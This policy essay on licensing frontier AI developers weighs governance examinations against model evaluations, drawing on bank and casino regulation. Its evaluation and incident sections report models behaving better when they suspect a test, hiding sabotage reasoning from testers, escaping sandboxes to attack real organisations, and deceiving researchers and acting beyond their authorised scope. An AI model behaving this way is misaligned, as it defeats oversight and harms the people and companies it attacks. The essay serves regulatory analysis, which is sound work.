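An authority that wants to act early on weak governance needs to know which of its criteria depend on evaluation results. Many criteria require an examiner to read a test report but not to rely on its results being accurate. Suppose a developer's testers find that a model can complete six of ten simulated attacks on a network, but an executive tells the board that it completed four. The executive has misled the board even if a better test would have shown that the model could complete only two.

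### Sorting the criteria

| Subject | Needs no model tests | Needs records of how the company handled its tests | Needs the results themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Who controls the developer, and whether they are fit to | Whether owners pressed staff to release a model after a bad result | Nothing |
| Executives | Experience, conflicts of interest, other jobs, candour | Whether they passed bad results to the board | Whether a decision to release was right |
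| Board and internal checks | Who can stop a launch, and who reports to whom | Whether directors heard about a disputed result | Which of two conflicting measurements was right |
| Safety management | Whether the framework gives each duty to a named person | Whether staff followed it, and whether a threshold moved after a test | Whether the thresholds are strict enough and the safeguards work |
| Safety culture | Whether managers punish people who raise concerns | Whether deadlines cut tests short | Nothing |
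| Commitments | Promises about money, staff or computing power | Promises to test, publish reports and admit outside testers | Promises to keep risk below a threshold |
| Security | Protection of model weights from thieves | Isolation of test environments from the internet | Whether the isolation would hold against the model inside it |

An authority could answer most of these questions without having to trust any test results. But the last column includes whether the model is dangerous, which is the question the public cares about most.

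### Borderline cases

Examiners can judge an executive's candour without testing models, because much of what executives must be honest about has nothing to do with models. For example, Helen Toner complained that Sam Altman had not told OpenAI's directors that he owned the company's start-up fund. If the disputed statement is about a test, examiners need the test report, but only to compare it with what the executive said.

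An honest statement that turns out to be wrong is harder to classify. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. It said the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude seemed to have believed its targets were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation because it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, and it admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The public correction counts in Anthropic's favour. An examiner would need expert analysis of the model to decide which explanation is correct, but could judge whether the July statement was honest from the company's messages that month alone, since they would show whether anyone had objected.

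The authority can assess the competence of a head of safety testing without new evaluation results. Nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably predict a model's behaviour in use, so even a capable person can run tests that miss something. The authority would learn more by asking candidates how their last set of evaluations failed and what they changed afterwards than by judging how good their tests are.

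An authority can test a developer's network security by hiring specialists to attack it, without learning anything about the developer's models. But an attack may now come from a model already running inside the network. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model) that contained an earlier model might not contain this one, so the authority would need capability results to judge whether the sandbox was strong enough. Without those results, it could still find out from configuration records whether anyone had checked that the sandbox was disconnected from the internet.

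An authority will sometimes have no evaluation result to judge. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). This is evidence about how the company handles testing, though it should not be treated as a failed test. An authority would ask for the reason. By then Anthropic had set new requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and one of that summer's incidents had happened in AISI's own test. Postponing so that AISI could first tighten its set-up would be fair, but postponing to keep the launch date would not. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

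### The case for judging companies without results

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. On 2 December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

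A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, and there is much less evidence about how awareness changes behaviour. In its own behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. The complaint is fair, because without that estimate a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit.

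One small experiment measured how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's general-release model, in an environment with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and its author calls it very tentative. If the result holds up more widely, Fable 5.2 would cheat about a fifth as often in announced tests as in unannounced ones.

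In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) described simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. In a later round, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish these simulations from real use when asked to. It also found that when Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way, the model often reasoned about the sabotage while presenting its work as harmless, which a tester who read only the finished work would have missed. This happened in 65% of such cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models.

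Models can cheat on a test as well as recognise it. During one cyber evaluation that UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI warns that its measured rates of cheating are lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some attempts. A test can also leave out the situation that matters. Anthropic had no warning from its pre-release audits of behaviour as bad as the summer's intrusions, partly because it had never tried a cyber exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs of simulation and signs of reality.

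None of these problems affects a share register or a record of who approved a launch. They also mostly make a model look safer than it is, so they weaken a clean result more than an alarming one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation. An authority could follow that advice without taking a pass as reassurance.

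However, distrusting evaluations does not justify relying on evidence about the company alone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release cannot be the main means of controlling AI, and prefers staged releases, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Incident handling partly concerns how the company operates, but live monitoring is another way of measuring the model, and AISI's December findings suggest that monitoring is also getting harder.

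### The case against

Many of the decisions an authority would most want to examine are responses to evaluations. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra because tests indicated that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. ARI's blueprint would have every developer define its thresholds by model behaviour or evaluation results. An examiner who knew that OpenAI had added safeguards, but not what Astra could do, could not tell whether they were excessive or far too weak.

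Poor evaluations also make the evidence about how a company responds to results unreliable. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, its developer will see few alarming results, so the company's files will contain few ignored warnings or cancelled launches. An examiner could easily mistake this for good management. The drill with an invented test result would not expose this problem.

The more fundamental objection is that a well-run company can build an unsafe model. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that the right choices can make them very small. If so, an authority could learn a great deal about risk by examining the company. Mowshowitz calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) and objects that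 Amodei asserts it without argument. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), thinks that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If Lifland is right, even an excellent company could fail to align such a system.

How much can be judged without evaluation results probably depends on the risk. Companies already know a lot about guarding secrets, so good management should do much to prevent the theft of model weights. There is much less reason to think good management is enough to prevent a loss of control.

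Nobody could have predicted from the companies' governance grades how their models would rank in AISI's tests of July 2026. Anthropic came first in both the Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's ratings, yet its restricted model Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI made 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 79 runs with the other models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and a single exercise cannot show that governance and model behaviour are unrelated.

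ARI concludes that a regulator needs both evaluation results and evidence from examining the company. The regulator can learn from evaluations that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, and from examining the company that it never ran the evaluation. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access to comparable evidence of both kinds and, according to the Federal Reserve's Inspector General, concentrated too much on process.

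### The intrusions of 2026

In three sets of cybersecurity tests, AI models attacked real people or organisations. Most of the tests required a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network.

| | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test of Mythos 5 | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the models reached outside systems | A misconfiguration left a partner's environment connected to the internet | AISI deliberately allowed internet access | The models hacked their way out |
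| What they did | Four Claude models broke into outside systems, in four incidents | Took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| Who was responsible for containment | Anthropic and its partner, Irregular | AISI | OpenAI |

The comparison helps to separate the model's behaviour from the company's. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) says that internet access was then standard in AISI's cyber tests, though it no longer is. Anthropic's mistakes in containing its own tests therefore can't explain what Mythos 5 did there. In Anthropic's tests, every model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the models behaved differently. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed,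 and 15 systems installed it. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission.

According to TechSpot, Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security". An authority could investigate that failure without evaluating any model, by asking who was supposed to check that the environment was offline and whether anybody did. It would also look at how the company found the incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and revealed three incidents, but missed some transcripts. The fourth, from January, came to light only in August, while the company was collecting files for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, notified the victims and gave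 METR access to its records and staff for at least eight weeks. An examiner should credit the company for the search and the disclosure, but hold against it the seven months that the January intrusion went unnoticed.

It is less clear how far to blame the company for the model's behaviour. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but found no single cause of the biased reasoning when it examined the training. Järviniemi and colleagues observed similar problems in other companies' models, although they were most prominent in Mythos 5. Behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence of careless management. Ignored warnings would be much better evidence, and there had been some warnings. Anthropic had described milder recklessness in earlier safety reports. In May, according to The Decoder, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some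 by escaping from sandboxes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had contributed to it. An authority could ask each company what it changed in its test environments between that report and July.

The problems at OpenAI began with experiments that started on 8 July. Redwood Research investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. An examiner would want to know when the first alert occurred and who saw it. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and made staff available to answer questions. Yet Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything, and California alleges that the company withheld the full list of incidents from the state. Openness towards invited researchers is good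 evidence of candour, but an authority should give more weight to how a company answers a regulator it did not choose.

### A shelved model and a delayed one

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in autumn 2026, for different reasons. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch in late September. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

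The cancellation is strong evidence that OpenAI can act on a bad result, because it gave up a launch that was weeks away. To confirm this, an examiner would need the test reports, the date of the decision, the names of anyone who had opposed it, and evidence of whether OpenAI had written down its standard before the tests. A rule that each model must do no worse than the last would be easy to meet after a badly behaved model. The examiner could establish all this without knowing whether the two evaluations were accurate. To judge whether the next model was better, or only better at recognising the same two tests, the authority would need results from tests that OpenAI had not designed.

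Anthropic's delay looks more independent of evaluations. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said the aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. By contrast, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing the company's training in August.

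An authority could verify much of Amodei's account from company records. It could check when Anthropic had scheduled the training run, whether the chips were ready in November, and what security work staff did in the meantime. If the chips were going to arrive late anyway, Anthropic lost very little by delaying. If they stood idle or did other work, that would be good evidence that Anthropic's managers will give up training time before something goes wrong. OpenAI's cancellation can't show this, because OpenAI had already seen a bad result.

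But ending the delay will depend on evidence that was not needed to start it. Anthropic says it now requires a higher standard of alignment, and it will presumably use evaluations to decide in January whether it has met that standard. There is already disagreement about whether the delay is long enough. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, while Lifland says Amodei's plans are a step in the right direction but do not go far enough. Company records could show that Anthropic kept its word about the six weeks, but not whether six weeks was enough.

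### What a second, independent check is worth

Evidence about the company can be useful even if it is weaker than evaluation results, as long as its errors have different causes. Suppose that 1,000 companies apply for a licence and 200 of them are unsafe. A review flags 70% of the unsafe companies and, by mistake, 20% of the safe ones. It passes 60 unsafe companies and 640 safe ones, so 8.6% of the companies that pass are unsafe. The table shows what happens when the authority reviews those 700 companies again.

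| | Unsafe companies that pass | Safe companies that pass | Risk that a company with a pass is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After the first review | 60 | 640 | 8.6% |
| Second review repeats the first | 60 | 640 | 8.6% |
| Second review repeats the first for half the companies, chosen at random | 39 | 576 | 6.3% |
| Second review is independent | 18 | 512 | 3.4% |
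| Second review is independent but flags only 40% of unsafe companies | 36 | 512 | 6.6% |

"Independent" here means that an unsafe company that passed the first review is as likely to fail the second as any other unsafe company, and the same is true of safe companies. The last row is the most relevant to a fitness test. A governance review that misses most unsafe companies still reduces the risk to 6.6%, whereas repeating a much better review does not reduce it at all.

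Two evaluations by different laboratories may be less independent than they look, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the other. Evaluation awareness would also weaken the first review. If it halved the share of unsafe companies flagged, from 70% to 35%, a company that passed would still have a 17% chance of being unsafe. Passing the weak governance review as well would lower that to 13%.

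These figures assume that badly governed companies are more likely to be unsafe. If governance and safety were unrelated, the governance review would flag safe and unsafe companies equally often. The risk would stay at 8.6% even though the authority had flagged another fifth of the companies. The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland therefore affects how much a fitness test can add. Even a useful second review would wrongly flag more safe companies. With two independent reviews, 288 of the 800 safe companies would fail at least one, so the authority would need to investigate a flag before acting on it.

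The two reviews can also easily lose their independence. If examiners know about a company's tests only from its own summaries, and evaluators receive only the model the company chooses to send, one dishonest executive can defeat both reviews. Examiners who have just seen a clean evaluation may also go easier on management. The authority could reduce these problems by collecting the files itself and having each team record its conclusions before seeing the other's. It would also have to avoid counting one bad test report in both reviews, a kind of double counting that banks complain about in their grades. Evidence about owners, conflicts of interest and candour overlaps least with the evaluations, so it makes the best second check, although it reveals the least about any particular model.

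## Granting, restricting and withdrawing the licence

An authority that has examined a developer's owners, executives, board, safety management, culture and record still has to turn its findings into a decision. Suppose it has used the bank examiners' scale, from 1 (best) to 5, to grade an invented applicant:

| Subject | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 2 | The founder controls the votes and has a clean record |
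| Executives | 2 | All are qualified; one has had to sell shares in a supplier |
| Board | 3 | Directors rarely meet the risk officer without the chief executive |
| Management system | 2 | Each threshold leads to an action by a named person |
| Culture | 4 | Two testers lost their teams after arguing for a delay |
| Record | 3 | Two safety reports came late, one without explanation |

The average grade is 2.7, which is close to the bankers' "needs improvement", so the company would probably get a licence with conditions. If the authority uses the worst grade instead, the company is a 4, or "deficient", and the authority would probably refuse it a licence.

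An average uses all the evidence and limits the effect of one mistaken grade. Suppose a sound company deserves a 2 on all six subjects, but examiners wrongly give a 4 one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the company has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of getting at least one 4, and the worst-grade rule would treat it as deficient. One mistake would raise its average only from 2 to 2.3. Culture is also the subject on which examiners are most likely to be wrong.

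But an average lets a company offset a serious fault with unrelated strengths. A developer that scored 1 on five criteria and 5 on a sixth because its executives were dishonest would average 1.7, much better than the invented applicant. Clear thresholds are also of little use if testers are afraid to report that a model has crossed one.

The Federal Reserve has tried something like the worst-grade rule. One Deficient-1 among three ratings used to cost a large banking group its "well managed" status. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve decided to tolerate one, partly because many groups with plenty of capital and cash were failing the test. Victoria's casino regulator rejects formulas altogether. "Suitability is not a mathematical exercise", it wrote in the VGCCC's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024), which calls suitability a value judgment. (VGCCC stands for Victorian Gambling and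 Casino Control Commission.)

Before deciding on a licence, an AI authority could have a separate team re-examine any subject graded 4 or 5. If the two teams' mistakes were independent, requiring the second team to confirm a 4 would reduce the sound company's chance of getting one from 47% to about 6%. For the invented applicant, the second team would find out why the testers lost their teams. If it confirmed that managers had punished them, the company should not get an unrestricted licence, whatever its average grade.

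### Choices short of refusal

The authority would have several milder measures available, and could combine them:

| Measure | Use on the invented applicant | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A board committee must approve any decision to move or dismiss a tester | Managers can punish staff in less visible ways |
| Growth limit | No training run larger than the last until the culture grade improves | Better algorithms can produce a more dangerous model from the same computing power |
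| Removal of an individual | The executive who broke up the teams must leave | The successor may do the same, and American bank law shows how hard removal can be |
| Outside monitor | Somebody the authority trusts attends release meetings and can veto a release | Managers may settle matters before the meeting |

Regulators have used all four measures on large companies. Wells Fargo is the best-known case of a growth limit, and Melbourne's casino is the best-known case of a monitor with a veto.

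### Wells Fargo under the asset cap

Employees of Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve announced that the bank could not grow beyond its end-of-2017 size of about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and controls. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. Wells Fargo agreed to replace four directors that year, and every current director had to sign the order.

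To end the cap, the bank had to write plans that the Federal Reserve accepted, carry them out, and pass a review by an outside firm. The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for that review, but the bank did not submit it until 2024.

A Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) explains some of the delay. When Charlie Scharf agreed to become chief executive in 2019, he thought the bank was probably less than a year from getting the cap lifted. Because progress on such orders is confidential, he learned only afterwards that the Federal Reserve had not even accepted the bank's plans. Regulators had also issued more than a dozen public orders and hundreds of private demands. In 2021 they sanctioned the bank again for slow progress on its mortgage business.

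Scharf replaced most of the leadership. According to CeFPro Connect, 150 of the top 220 executives came from outside the bank. The bank sold its asset manager, its student loans and other businesses, and cut nearly 60,000 jobs. It spent about $2 billion a year on risk and controls, and the outside review alone cost about $100 million. By one estimate, the cap cost it almost $39 billion in profits. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo sheds asset cap, ending seven years of handcuffs* reports that Bank of America and Citigroup each grew by 44% during the cap, and JPMorgan Chase by 76%.

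The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after the outside review and its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after the bank had completed a second outside review and shown that its improvements were effective, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much safer the bank became. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the lifting of the cap an "outrageous giveaway" and demanded five years of examination reports, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Feds lift Wells Fargo $2T asset cap penalty imposed after fake account*. In an earlier letter to the Federal Reserve, she pointed out that the OCC had taken a new enforcement action against the bank in September 2024. The changes in staff and spending are real, but the evidence that they worked is mostly in reviews the public cannot read. An AI authority should publish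 its conditions and the company's progress on each, with security details removed. That would also let a new chief executive know what they were taking on.

The cap worked as an incentive because it became more expensive every year without forcing the bank to close a branch. A similar limit would be much harsher on an AI developer. Amodei called a six-week delay in training "very substantial", so a developer whose growth was limited for even one year might no longer be at the frontier, and the authority might hesitate to impose such a limit. It would do better to set short limits with a published test for ending them than to copy the bank's open-ended cap.

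### Crown's two years to reform

Crown Melbourne runs Victoria's only casino. In October 2021 a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, found that the company had facilitated or ignored money laundering, underpaid its casino tax, exploited gamblers and misled its regulators. *The path to suitability*, by the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, calls the finding that Crown was unsuitable "inevitable", but the commission recommended that Crown keep its licence for the time being.

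Lawyers for Crown's directors had told the responsible minister in a letter that losing the licence could put the company in default on its loans and threaten more than 11,000 jobs. The commission called the letter "chutzpah" and thought the claims overstated, because another operator would probably buy such a profitable casino. It accepted that immediate cancellation could seriously harm Victoria's economy and innocent businesses nearby, but it decided against immediate cancellation mainly because it believed Crown had the will and capacity to reform.

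The commission also had to deal with the Knightsbridge case, a British precedent from the early 1980s. Three gambling clubs had lost their licences for serious breaches, and their owners then sold them. The Court of Appeal held that a licensing authority must consider whether new owners and managers have made a company fit, but can still cancel the licence. Otherwise, owners could run a club disgracefully and sell it with its licence intact, so they would have little to fear. An AI authority would face the same problem if a disgraced founder sold a developer to a respectable buyer. It could approve the sale but require the founder to give up part of the proceeds.

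Under the law at the time, the regulator could have suspended the licence and appointed a manager to run the casino. The commission thought this would probably halt Crown's reforms and would take months to arrange, because the casino shares staff and buildings with hotels and restaurants. It instead recommended a special manager who would leave the directors in charge but could give them binding instructions and veto their decisions. After two years, Crown would lose its licence unless the regulator was "clearly satisfied" that it had become suitable.

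Parliament adopted the plan. The regulator also prepared for another operator to take over if Crown failed, and made Crown pay for the preparations. Crown changed in several ways:

- Blackstone, an American investment company, bought Crown's parent, and the former dominant shareholder left. Blackstone may not interfere with Crown Melbourne's managers.
- Four of the six directors are independent, and the law now requires an independent majority.
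- Customers must use a registered card and set a limit before playing gambling machines.
- Crown stopped dealing with junkets, the agents who brought in wealthy gamblers and exposed the casino to organised crime.
- The regulator fined Crown A$250 million. A federal court added A$450 million for money-laundering failures at the Melbourne and Perth casinos.

The Special Manager for the Melbourne Casino Operator, Crown, collected evidence similar to what an AI examiner would collect. Appendices to his *Special Manager's Final Report* (2023) list the board meetings his office attended and the instructions he gave, and analyse staff surveys and discussions with employees. In March 2024 the regulator declared itself clearly satisfied that Crown was suitable. It noted that Crown had still not behaved like a suitable company just after the royal commission, but had since become cooperative.

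Crown has broken rules since. Business News Australia's *Crown Melbourne fined $2m after 242 excluded gamblers manage to evade detection* reports breaches between October 2023 and May 2024, some before the regulator cleared the company and some after. The regulator blamed faulty systems rather than deliberate disregard. According to Gaming Intelligence, at least 22 customers also gambled past their limits on machines, although the card system was one of the regulator's reasons for clearing Crown. These failures are much less serious than laundering money for criminals. They suggest the reforms were real but the regulator was right to keep inspecting.

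### Licensees too important to close

Southbank Local News' *Royal Commission “didn’t go hard” enough on Crown* quoted a critic who said the casino had become "too big to fail and too big to regulate". Wells Fargo's size also limited its regulator. In April 2020 the bank said the cap limited it to $10 billion of applications for emergency pandemic loans, as Price reported for Reuters. Three days later the Federal Reserve (2020) stopped counting those loans towards the cap, but required the bank to pass the benefits from them to the Treasury or to approved nonprofits, so the exception helped small businesses without rewarding Wells Fargo.

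In both cases the regulator needed the company to keep operating. Victoria's threat was more believable because the licence would end automatically and another operator could have taken over. An AI authority could copy both features. Delay would then count against the company, which would avoid the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors kept gathering evidence before they acted.

An AI developer would be harder to replace than a casino. Rivals could serve many of its customers, but they might not have enough chips, and businesses with software built around its model would need time to switch. Unlike an empty casino, a closed developer could also still be dangerous, because it would have its model weights but might no longer have the revenue to pay the people guarding them. The authority would need a plan for who would take custody of the weights, run the models that hospitals or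 power companies relied on, and keep the safety staff employed.

Separate licences for development and deployment, which Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023, would make withdrawal less drastic. The authority could stop a company from training new models while customers continued to use the old ones, though this would not help if the old models were the danger.

### Supervision after the grant

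ARI's August 2026 blueprint best describes how American supervision might work day to day. Its inspectors could support both a licence and a test of owners and executives, though it proposes neither. It would cover any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

ARI's standing teams, modelled on the Federal Reserve's, would examine each developer's safety practices. Other officials would test the developer's models, including those it uses only internally. Most examinations would be scheduled, but an incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra one.

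Developers would also report every quarter on how much of their research AI was doing, including the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of that work's output that humans had checked. They would have four business days to report a major change. These reports would help because a company that automates its research could change faster than examiners can complete a review, a problem the banking model does not solve. ARI would not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, so developers would have less reason to avoid looking for bad news.

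In an emergency, senior officials could halt work on a model or recall it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was occurring or imminent. That standard would be hard to apply to weak governance alone, so a licensing authority would still need slower powers, such as licence conditions and growth limits, for a company that punishes its testers but has not yet caused an emergency.

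### Finding and paying the examiners

ARI does not specify a number of examiners. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, has a budget of $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for at least $100 million a year.

Governance examinations might add roughly $60 million a year, four times CAISI's present budget, if ten developers each had a team of 15 examiners and each examiner cost $400,000 a year including overheads. That is still tiny compared with what the developers spend. Crown paid for its special manager and for the regulator's review, and a licence could require AI developers to pay in the same way. Congress should set the fees, so that a company could not threaten to withhold money from its examiners.

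Pay is a harder problem, because developers can offer experienced researchers far more than a normal government salary. ARI suggests using the special pay and hiring rules of a national laboratory. A fitness test also needs fewer AI researchers than model testing does. Former bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and auditors could do much of the work on ownership, conflicts of interest and boards, with a few specialists to stop executives from misleading them on technical points.

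### Capture and the advantage to incumbents

Examiners who spend years inside one company may come to see its problems as its managers do, and some will hope to work there. With only five to ten developers, they would also have few other places to use what they had learned. ARI would rotate the teams and restrict moves between examiners and the companies they examine. But strict limits on later jobs would discourage good applicants, and a change of team at Silicon Valley Bank contributed to months of delay. The authority could replace a third of each team every year, so that new examiners always worked beside people who knew the company.

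ARI is more cautious about private verifiers. They would take part in examinations only once the government had certified that enough qualified firms existed, and would start by working alongside government examiners. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. A marked difference between two examinations would prompt a review, which could expose a lenient verifier unless both examiners were lenient.

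Licensing can also protect existing licence holders from competition. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 10% of a $100 million training budget but only 0.1% of a $10 billion one. Incumbents would also have executives with relevant experience and a track record. The authority could reduce this advantage by charging fees in proportion to spending and giving newcomers provisional licences that limit what they may train. It should not waive the checks on honesty or the security of model weights, since a model stolen from a small company can do as much damage as one stolen from a large company.

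The fear of closing an important company gives large developers a less obvious advantage. If the authority withdrew licences from small developers but gave large ones another two years, growing would help protect a developer from losing its licence. Preparing a replacement plan for the largest developers first would weaken that protection.

### Political misuse

Sexton compares how the federal government treated two developers in 2026. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5, after another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced a very different response, and asks whether the administration was punishing Anthropic after its relationship with the Department of War broke down. The government later lifted the restrictions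 without explaining what had changed.

The comparison does not prove favouritism, because Sexton does not report that anyone had brought officials a similar discovery about GPT-5.5. But nobody outside the government could rule favouritism out, and a fitness test would give officials more opportunity for it. An official could punish a company by treating an executive's political opinions as a sign of bad character, or help a friendly company by finding that its owners had integrity despite doubts about them.

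Bank regulators have recently dealt with a similar complaint about "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity will harm a bank. Critics said examiners used this vague idea to press banks into dropping lawful but unpopular customers. The Federal Reserve removed reputation risk from examinations in June 2025 and proposed in February 2026 to make the change permanent. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments*, the proposal restates a policy against pushing banks to drop customers over their protected beliefs or speech, or over lawful but politically unpopular business.

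A fitness test can't drop reputation entirely, because it has to assess whether executives are honest. But it can define reputation by specific evidence, such as convictions, regulators' findings and false statements to directors or officials, and exclude political views, donations and criticism of the government. This narrower definition would miss some real warning signs that are hard to document, but it seems justified because it would make the licensing power harder to abuse.

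Sexton considers whether private auditors could keep politics out of decisions, but notes that the FRONTIER Act would leave the power to suspend a model with the Secretary of Commerce. Auditors paid by developers might also be too lenient. ARI relies more on courts and on criteria written into law, and would end the system after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date would force a review, but it could also encourage a company under restrictions to wait for the system to end. Wells Fargo took eight years to satisfy its order, almost as long as the system would last without renewal.

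Victoria's regulator used a simpler safeguard in Crown's case, which five commissioners decided. They published 20 pages of reasons, including the problems that remained. Bank regulators keep their ratings secret partly because bad news can cause depositors to run. AI developers have no depositors, so an AI authority could publish its grades for each subject and its reasons for treating developers differently. If it suspended one developer's licence but not a rival's, the rival's customers and the courts could read why.
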